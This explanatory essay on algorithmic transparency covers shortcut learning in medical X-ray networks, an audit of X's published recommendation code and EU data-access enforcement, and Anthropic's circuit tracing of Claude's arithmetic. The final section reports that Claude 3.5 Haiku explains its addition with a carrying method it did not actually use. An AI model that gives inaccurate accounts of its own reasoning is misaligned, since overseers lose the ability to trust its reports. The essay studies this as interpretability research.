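To look for the features that COVID-19 detectors used, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generator network to alter uninfected X-rays until another network could not distinguish them from infected ones, and a second generator to do the reverse. This produces realistic counterfactual images rather than scattered, invisible pixel changes. The generators made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but also altered markers and image borders. The detectors nearly always changed their classification of the altered images, so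 the alterations must have included much of what they used. The method cannot measure how much each alteration contributed.

The team inferred that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease, rather than measuring it directly. They based this on the drop in performance at new hospitals and the fact that some shortcuts would still work there. For example, the networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body. If infected patients were more often men at both the original and the new hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and pass the external test.

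A common remedy is to train a network so that its features no longer contain information about where an image came from. Janizek explained in a news item by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that this fails on data like the first dataset. When source and diagnosis coincide perfectly, removing all information about the source also removes the information needed for the diagnosis.

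Another approach is to check the data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can rule out only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

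The flawed detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed one of the systems, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

### Race, and cues that nobody could locate

Networks that read medical images had shown different error rates for different racial groups, although radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can. The study is better known by the name of Judy Gichoya, the first author of its 2022 journal version. The researchers used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one.

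On three large chest X-ray collections, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers tested a network on a collection from another hospital system, the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. Changing hospitals had exposed flaws in the pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors, but it revealed nothing here because whatever these networks used was present in every collection.

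The researchers then tried out possible explanations one by one.

| Possible cue | Test | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Illnesses | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | Predict race from these two facts alone | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Darken the brightest areas of the X-rays, then retrain | 0.94 to 0.96 |

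None of the first three cues predicts race well, and the networks hardly needed the fourth. Banerjee and colleagues next looked for the part of the image the networks relied on. Five radiologists studied Grad-CAM maps and found no consistent region, and covering the highlighted areas still left an AUC above 0.86. The team then divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks to tell White patients from others. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, while training on a single square gave AUCs between 0.60 and 0.88. No single square was therefore necessary and most were nearly sufficient, a redundancy that a heat map of one network cannot show.

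Filtering the images did not isolate the cue either. Networks could identify race from blurred images until the blur became obvious, and from images reduced to fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. The researchers concede that a combination of many weak factors, including scanner settings and body shape, might explain the result, but they could not find a combination that did.

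A network's ability to identify race doesn't prove that diagnostic networks use race, and the study's evidence on this point is indirect. The researchers took a network trained to detect disease, froze its filters and trained only a new final layer to predict race. This layer reached 0.86 for Black patients, so information about race was available to the disease detector. The experiment doesn't show whether any diagnosis depended on that information, because only the new layer was trained with race labels.

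The reporters in Rotterdam could change everyone's recorded gender, but an X-ray has no field for race, and nobody knows which features of the image to change instead. A radiologist who has only the image cannot notice that a network makes more errors on Black patients. A hospital can compare error rates between groups if it links the results to patients' records, and the researchers recommend checking for racial bias this way.

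### A network that adds up patches

Some designers have tried to build the explanation into the network. *MedicalPatchNet*, a newer design, cuts the X-ray into patches, scores each patch separately with a neural network and combines the scores. Each patch's contribution is part of the calculation, like the points in Amsterdam's tables, so Grad-CAM isn't needed to find it. Its AUC was 0.907 over ten kinds of finding, against 0.908 for a standard network, and 0.902 against 0.911 over all fourteen kinds in the data.

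This supports Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be much less accurate, and does so in a field where her argument had seemed least likely to apply. The design would expose a detector that responds to a metal token, since the patch with the token would contribute most of the score. But it still uses an ordinary neural network inside each patch, so it shows where the evidence is but not what it is. It would help little with a cue like race, which seems to be present in most parts of an X-ray.

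Better model designs also do not fix bad data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives shortcut learning as a major reason why a review found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and adds that more data does not necessarily help. It proposes software that checks large image collections for such problems before anyone trains a model on them.

### Is tested reliability enough?

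The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate at its task, and that doctors should not insist on understanding how it works. Medicine has long used treatments that work for unknown reasons, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effect. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma generalized this position in 2021 as computational reliabilism. This view holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

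Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers may rely on machine learning they cannot follow, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Where such checks exist, they see little need for explanations. The condition excludes some cases, such as models that depend on simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Astronomers do not fully understand these simulations, and a model that depends on them inherits their faults.

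In radiology, the labels can play the same role as the simulations. A program derived the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports, and it counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility. Reproducing these labels perfectly would show only that a network agrees with the program. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as from the image, so an independent check would need more than the report.

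The usual objection to reliabilism is that networks that rely on shortcuts pass ordinary tests. The pneumonia detector's AUC of 0.931 was measured on images it had never processed, which is how most developers measure accuracy. London and his allies can answer that this was a poor test, and that testing in Indiana exposed the fault without anyone understanding the network. That is right about Indiana but doesn't cover shortcuts that work everywhere, such as chest drains. To find that one, someone must first suspect that drains matter, then test the network separately on patients with and without them.

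Even incomplete understanding helps here. DeGrave's team swapped the markers because the heat maps had highlighted them, and the result of the swap did not depend on whether the maps accurately reflected how the network worked. The team concluded that explanation methods should be a precondition for clinical use, which goes further than the evidence. In the study of race, the same kind of map produced no lead, and comparing error rates between groups would be the better safeguard.

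The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know how often it will be right, which good trials could measure. A patient whose pneumonia the system missed wants to know what went wrong in her case, and she cannot learn that from an error rate. A patient harmed by a drug may face the same uncertainty, so London could reply that medicine already accepts it.

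John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for explanation may involve a double standard, because people expect a level of explanation from machines that human experts often do not reach (summarised in Müller 2020, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). A radiologist, for example, may recognise pneumonia at a glance and put together her reasons afterwards, and nobody can check those reasons by inspecting her neurons.

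The comparison also shows that using an apparent shortcut is sometimes good practice. A radiologist who knows that a patient comes from a ward with a lot of pneumonia will reasonably take this into account. But she knows she has done so, and the doctor who reads her report can ask her about it. If a network has picked up the ward from the look of the image, a doctor who then adjusts the score for the ward counts the ward twice, as the judge in Wisconsin did with Loomis's arrests.

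Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against requiring a complete account of a network's calculation when nobody requires one of a radiologist, but a weaker case against requiring tests. A network can read the same X-ray a thousand times in minutes, with a different patch changed each time and no memory of earlier readings, which a radiologist cannot do. A shared network would also repeat a mistake in every hospital that installs it. Hospitals therefore have good reason to demand more of a network than of one member of staff.

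## X's published recommendation code

Civio spent seven years pursuing the code of one Spanish benefits program, but anyone can download much of the code behind X's For You feed, the stream of recommended posts that users see when they open the app. The platform, then called Twitter, released the first version on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X updated the release in July 2023 and September 2025, then published rewritten code in a separate repository in January 2026.

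In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far X's September 2025 code release lets an outsider follow the feed's decisions. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of platform algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code, and that study looked at news apps.

### Walking back from the timeline

X builds the feed in four stages. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts she doesn't. Machine-learning models score the candidates. Filters applied before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. Finally, X mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and other items, such as suggested accounts.

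The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines of code but omits many settings, so even a complete reading would miss much of what determines the feed. Bekavac and Mayer therefore used X's announcements and help pages to list the components that X described as live or new. They then started from the code that assembles the timeline and traced each signal back until they found its origin in the release or reached something outside it. They relied only on the code for claims about how it works.

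They also checked whether each component was reachable, meaning that the pipeline registered for the For You feed calls it. Programmers often leave old code in place, and a reader who finds a rule in a file can easily assume it still applies.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula for an account's reputation score |
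| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers scores for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The step that attaches labels from Grok, X's own language model |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | The table that lists "evergreen" posts |

An outsider can recompute a Class I component by hand. For the reputation score, X first calculates an account's PageRank, which is higher if well-ranked accounts follow it, and then converts it:

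reputation = round(130 + 5.21·ln(PageRank)), limited to the range 0 to 100

X's formula gives an account with a PageRank of one in a million a reputation score of 58 points, and an account with ten times that PageRank 70. X then deducts points from accounts that follow many more people than follow them. But the 2025 feed uses the score only as an input to a ranking model that X has not released, so nobody can work out from the formula how much reputation matters.

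These classes are based on access, not comprehensibility. If X released that ranking model with all its weights, the model would count as fully inspectable, although it might be as hard to understand as the networks that read X-rays.

### A paying user's reply in a stranger's feed

To show how the classes work, Bekavac and Mayer follow one kind of post through the code, a reply from a user who has a blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow. X sells the checkmark as part of its Premium subscription.

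1. **Sourcing.** A service merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each contributes (Class II), and several sources query indexes that X has not released (Class III).
2. **Early filters.** The code drops the reply if it is at least 48 hours old, a duplicate or already seen. These rules are fully visible (Class I).
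3. **Added information.** Outside services supply the author's checkmark status, a number for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (Class III).
4. **Ranking.** Navi, an unreleased model, predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the post or answer it (Class III). The code combines them into a score with weights and factors that X sets elsewhere (Class II).
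5. **Late filters.** If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters are readable, but the flags come from outside the release (Class II over Class III).
6. **Mixing.** The code inserts advertisements and other modules at fixed positions (Class I). One of them, a video carousel, depends on a product whose code is missing (Class IV).

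The calculation in the fourth step is short. With p for the predicted probabilities and w for their weights, the reply's score is

0.75 × 0.75 × (w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + w₁₅·p₁₅)

The reply's weighted sum is multiplied by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the sum. If nothing else adjusts the scores, the reply needs a sum about 1.78 times as high to match an original post from an account the viewer follows. Both factors are defaults. If X used 0.9 for each instead, the reply would keep 0.81 of its sum.

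The default factors also do not show that paying users' replies do badly on X. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the European Commission's finding that X makes users' replies to other people's posts more visible if they subscribe, and more so at higher subscription tiers. The Commission was describing the whole service, while the 0.5625 comes from the code for a single feed.

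The release is least informative about the weights. It lists 30, all with a default of 0.0. Those values make the weighted sum zero for every post, so X cannot be using them to rank posts.

Twitter had been more open in 2023, when a file accompanying the code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. An invented example with two posts shows how much this matters:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as much as a like | Score if a reply counts 27 times as much |
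|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Post B | 5% | 2% | 0.07 | 0.59 |

The model's predictions are the same in both cases, but the order of the posts reverses. Old weights are of little help because platforms adjust them often, as noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Twitter had changed the 2023 file once by the time the institute wrote about it.

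### Thirteen dead-ends

Bekavac and Mayer call it a dead-end when running code depends on something the release doesn't contain. They found 13:

| What is missing | Dead-ends | What an auditor cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models, the service for interest scores, and the data and settings behind the reputation score | 4 | How far a checkmark, a reputation or a shared interest raises a post |
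| Grok's prompts and model, the definitions of its labels, and the IDs of its topic categories | 3 | Why a post counts as spam or low quality |
| The sources of the evergreen table, the evergreen video index and the non-blue verification badges | 3 | Who or what selects these posts and accounts |
| The product behind the video carousel | 1 | How X chooses and ranks those videos |
| The values of the 30 ranking weights, and the switches for Grok and other components | 2 | Which behaviour X rewards, and which components run at all |

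The published code shows only in outline how X treats evergreen posts, which an internal table marks for additional routes into people's feeds. The 2025 code adds several such routes, including one across national borders, but all of them are switched off by default. Evergreen posts that go through the main ranking must still be less than 48 hours old. The release does not give the criteria for inclusion in the table, so a user could not find out why her post was left out or whether the table affected her feed.

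Some gaps are easy to defend, because spammers who knew the exact thresholds could evade the filters and competitors could copy the ranking. Withholding the engagement weights is harder to defend, because Twitter published a set of them in 2023. Bekavac and Mayer ask X to publish the values it uses, mark which code is live and date each release so that auditors know which version of the feed it describes. Even then, outsiders would need something like Kroll's cryptographic proofs to know that X runs the published code.

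### Old rules for paying users

The 2025 release also contains files that read 36 settings not defined anywhere in it. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36 defined in the July 2023 version, so they are not further dead-ends. The files belong to older pipelines that the For You feed no longer calls. The settings include the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranking model and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts.

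One of these leftovers is an exemption from a 2023 rule. The rule normally required some link to the viewer's network, such as a like from someone she follows, before a stranger's post could reach her, but it exempted verified authors by default. The exemption is still in the 2025 files, though in the released code the For You feed never runs it. Someone who searched the files for the word "verified" could easily make the false accusation that paying users still skip the rule.

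Other advantages for subscribers have disappeared from the code. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Bekavac and Mayer could trace the change because the repository keeps earlier versions.

Paying may still help in less visible ways. Navi receives the author's checkmark status as an input and could use it to raise or lower a score. An older recommendation service, which the released code for push notifications still calls, puts posts by authors with a blue checkmark first by default. A researcher with access to the model could measure the effect on ranking by running Navi twice on the same posts and changing only the checkmark, much as the Rotterdam reporters changed the recorded gender.

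The reachability check shows only which code the release connects to the feed, and X may have connected the code on its own servers differently. Bekavac and Mayer therefore present their results as statements about the released code, and say they cannot tell which parts are active or how often any rule applies.

### From classifiers to Grok's labels

In the 2023 design, X's moderation relied on classifiers trained to recognise specific kinds of content. The company published the training code for one that detects abuse, including its eight labels, but withheld the weights and the data. With them, a researcher could have studied how the classifier distinguished abusive posts from acceptable ones.

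The 2025 code moves part of this work to Grok, which can attach 13 annotations to each post, including flags for spam and gore, a "slop score" and a topic category. Any programmer can read the filter that uses the spam flag, which removes a post if the flag is set, but the release does not define spam, slop or low quality. An author could therefore learn that a filter removed her post because Grok flagged it as spam, but not why Grok flagged it.

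A label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press, according to files that a third party posted online.

The most sensitive annotation labels a post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only to collect statistics and does not affect recommendations. The audit supports this for the released code, where no filter, factor or model input uses the label. However, the code can record how many left, right and neutral posts it showed each viewer, along with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and outsiders cannot find out whether X has turned it on or what X does with the records.

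In 2023 Twitter deleted from its public repository code that measured how often it showed posts from specific groups of users, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had stopped measuring this or had only stopped publishing the code.

The pipeline reads Grok's labels from a store that holds one set per post. If X keeps that store, an auditor can establish which label a filter used without running Grok. Bekavac and Mayer therefore somewhat overstate the difficulty when they argue that publishing Grok's prompts and weights would still not make its labels reproducible, because the model may label the same post differently when rerun. It is harder to establish why Grok assigned a label, since neither the stored label nor a rerun explains this.

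### The rewritten repository

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish within seven days all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks. The release came on 20 January. According to PPC Land (2026), it contained neither the advertising code nor a trained model, and was a single upload with no earlier versions. It therefore lacked the kind of history that had let Bekavac and Mayer trace the old boosts.

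xAI's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), claims that the new system has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that people have designed, such as the reputation score. Instead, Phoenix, a neural network based on Grok, learns from the viewer's history of likes, replies and other actions. For each candidate post, it predicts the probability that she will take each of 15 actions, including blocking or reporting the author.

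People still make some of the choices. Twelve filters remove posts by rule, and further steps lower the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The final score is again a weighted sum of the predictions. According to the documentation, likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones, but it does not give the values.

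An update on 15 May 2026 filled some of the gaps. It added code for placing advertisements in the feed and for classifying posts, including spam detection, as well as a trained "mini" version of Phoenix of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders can therefore run the published system from start to finish for the first time. However, the rankings they get come from the mini model, and they cannot check how often these would match X's rankings without the model that X uses. The documentation lists only this one update, made 16 weeks after the release. A four-weekly schedule would have produced four in that time.

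Nobody can tell what Phoenix rewards by reading it, as they could with the old reputation formula. But Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, which helps with tracing. An auditor with the right model and the viewer's history could recompute one post's predictions without reconstructing the rest of the feed.

The audit did not cover this repository, because X's help pages still referred to the old one and the analysis had begun before the new one appeared. This limits what the audit can establish about the feed people see today. According to Social Media Today, Musk said in January that the feed had been "purely AI" since November. If so, the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined was out of date about two months after X released it.

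### What EU law lets researchers demand

All these releases were voluntary, so X decided what they contained. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to describe the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language and to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how the systems work.

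Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required platforms to give them access to publicly visible data, in real time where technically possible. Article 40(4) covers internal data and took full effect in October 2025, as Marsh and Seiling explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026). Researchers apply for internal data through a national regulator, which vets them. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable data access vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026.

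Bekavac and Mayer intend their list of dead ends as a guide to what such applications should ask for, such as the values of the 30 weights or a sample of stored Grok labels. Article 40(4) neither mentions nor excludes source code. Both routes serve research on systemic risks, such as effects on elections, and are not designed for a user who wants to know what happened to her own post.

### The fine and X's appeal

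On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, summarises the three grounds: the blue checkmark misled users because anyone could buy it without X verifying their identity, the public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and X obstructed researchers who sought public data. The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine.

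The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests. X's confidentiality argument was weak because it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, and Musk and his companies filed separate appeals. The company called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accused officials of "prosecutorial bias" (Brussels Signal, *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

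X nevertheless proposed changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X would process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop using contract terms to prohibit them from collecting public data automatically. X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions.

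Approved researchers may still receive data of little use for tracing. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) compared what Instagram and TikTok show their users with what they give researchers. TikTok's research service supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that the platform sends to a user's browser. On both platforms, most of the missing fields recorded the platform's own actions, such as moderation labels and signs that it had ranked a post down. X's plan does not rule out the same omissions.

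### The Berlin ruling

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin organisation that studies public debate, obtained a court order without waiting for the Commission. On 5 November 2025, DRI asked X for unrestricted access to public data from January to June 2026 so that it could study risks to the Hungarian election in April. X refused on 12 December, and DRI went to court five days later, according to the judgment of the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026).

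DRI acted quickly because it had lost an earlier case about the German election, in which the judges thought it had waited too long to claim urgency. This time the regional court held that it had no jurisdiction because X's European company is registered in Ireland. On 17 February 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, treating the refusal of access as a tort, a civil wrong for which EU rules allow a claimant to sue outside the defendant's home country. It ordered X to give DRI access without quotas until 30 June.

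X had also argued that only individuals count as researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims, but the judges rejected both arguments. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who write from the plaintiffs' side in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, think the ruling matters most because the judges recognised access as a right that researchers can enforce themselves. Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, but they often follow such precedents.

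"We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want," Musk responded, as quoted in The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*. DRI wanted figures on the reach and engagement of posts about the election, which the code does not contain. Such figures can reveal that one party's posts spread further than another's. Twitter's own researchers once found a similar pattern in six of seven countries, where the feed amplified the mainstream right more than the left. Whether such a gap comes from the ranking weights, paid checkmarks or what users chose to share cannot be determined from reach figures, or from the published code as long as its weights are listed as 0.0.

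## How a language model adds two numbers

Outsiders could not study how X's feed scores a post, because X withheld the model it uses. Anthropic has all the weights of its language model, Claude, but could not tell how Claude does simple addition by reading them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of its research, the company acknowledges that developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

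In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that recovers part of the calculation behind a language model's answer. Their clearest example is 36 + 59, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

### Two routes to 95

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs 95. Researchers found that the model runs several calculations side by side to get this answer, whereas someone adding on paper would start with the ones, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

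One calculation estimates the size of the sum. Components that respond to numbers of roughly the right size activate a component for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for "the sum is near 92". A second calculation finds the last digit. Components for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a component for that pair of endings. This component works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates another for "the sum ends in 5".

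Neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough to determine the sum. A sum near 92 could be 89 or 94, and a last digit of 5 fits 85, 95 and 105. Of those three, 95 is closest to 92. An estimate that is off by up to 4 still gives 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. This account is simplified, because the last step actually adds up support for many possible answers, and the model also uses a third path of medium precision.

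The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same components as before. The reply describes a correct method that the model had not used.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever weight changes reduced its errors. Such an explanation would fail the European court's test in CK's case because it does not describe the procedure "actually applied". The reasoning that models write before they answer can also misdescribe how they reach the answer, which matters for the agents in the next case.

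### Why single neurons are hard to read

Claude is a transformer, a network that keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. The MLP is a small network like the one in the council example, and its units are called neurons.

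Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron is unlikely to stand for just "ends in 6". Researchers think this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them. They call this superposition.

Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts. "Ends in 6" activates the first neuron, "French text" activates the second, and "basketball" activates both equally. An observer who sees only the first neuron can't tell whether a number ending in 6 or basketball activated it. Looking at both neurons helps, but if both are active, the cause could be basketball or a French text with a number ending in 6. If each concept is rare, basketball is usually the right explanation because it requires only one concept.

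### A replacement with readable parts

The method relies on keeping the number of active concepts small. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLPs with units that people can read more easily. This network is a kind of transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored as a way to replace a dense layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time.

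The units of the transcoder are called features. A feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream x at one layer:

a = w·x if w·x is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

An active feature then contributes to the imitated MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so Ameisen and colleagues call their version a cross-layer transcoder. Training adjusts the weights to make this expression small:

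Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ·Σ tanh(c·‖d‖·a)

The first sum runs over the layers and measures how far the imitated output ŷ is from the real output y. The second runs over the features and adds a penalty for each active one, where d stands for the feature's output weights and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more than a fairly active one, and the sum approximates the number of active features. λ sets how much this number matters compared with accuracy.

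The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading text that activates it and looking at the tokens it makes more likely. For addition, they could check the labels better by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a pair of last digits appears as a regular grid.

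The imitation is far from perfect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer research model at once, and the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of their test cases. They tested only cases where the model's top prediction was correct and had a probability below 80 per cent, which left out the easiest ones.

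### From features to a graph

To study one prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each token's information comes from, at their values in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

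Freezing these parts turns the influence of one feature on another into a multiplication:

influence = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

An example with invented numbers shows how the pair feature switches on. "Ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. "Ends in 9" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the threshold is 3, neither input reaches it alone, but their total of 3.8 does, and the pair feature switches on.

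The model needs this intermediate step for the same reason the council's network needed a hidden layer. A feature that read the two numbers directly could not detect a sum of 5, because any weighted sum that exceeds the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 also exceeds it for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4.

An attribution graph is the network of all these influences for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs, and its arrows carry the influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It converts the arrows into each node's positive shares of influence, collects them in a matrix A and computes

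B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct influence, A² covers paths of two arrows, and so on. If a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40 per cent of the input to the answer, the first gets 20 per cent for that path. The program discards nodes whose total influence on the answer is small.

Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report how this score falls as the graph shrinks for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

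| Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, and most of the components in the account of 36 + 59 are such groups. They tried to automate the grouping and labelling of features, but no automatic grouping method was good enough, and people's labels were generally more reliable than those from an automated pipeline. Language models did help to score how interpretable large numbers of features are, and features from bigger transcoders scored better.

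### Changing the features in the real model

The graph describes the replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about Claude are hypotheses. To test them, the researchers change the activity of a group of features in Claude itself, typically to the negative of its original value, and see how this affects other features and the answer.

Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the features of the last-digit path but hardly changed the estimate of the sum's size. The model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if both numbers ended in 9, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence for any exact account of how the last-digit path works.

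A result from outside arithmetic is more persuasive. The feature for a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two 9s, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A label based only on a few sums would probably not have let them predict this change.

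These tests are coarse, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, and they choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. The way they make the change also guarantees some agreement between graph and model, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output.

Broader checks support short chains of influence in the graph more than long ones. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after a change, the replacement model responded much as the real model did, but the differences grew over later layers.

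### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and they warn that even these capture only a small part of the mechanism. When the method works, a trained reader can spot the main steps in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but the tests take additional time.

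Each graph accounts for one output token. Tracing 100 disputed one-word answers would take up to 200 hours of reading if every graph were clear, but at the reported rate about 75 of the graphs would be unclear. A refusal letter written by a model has hundreds of tokens, although an investigator might need to trace only the few that state the result.

Attention is a major reason why tracing fails. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked the text after "(B)" as the position of the correct answer. It did not show how the model selected 1945, because that selection happens through attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and does not explain.

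In another case, the model refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. This is a serious gap when a model invents an answer, which may have happened because a feature for "can't answer" stayed inactive.

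### Doubts about the features

A feature may have a clear label and still be a poor unit of explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for one feature active in all of them, but each feature they found covered only some contexts. Larger transcoders imitate the model better, but their features are more specific, so they split a simple idea into more pieces.

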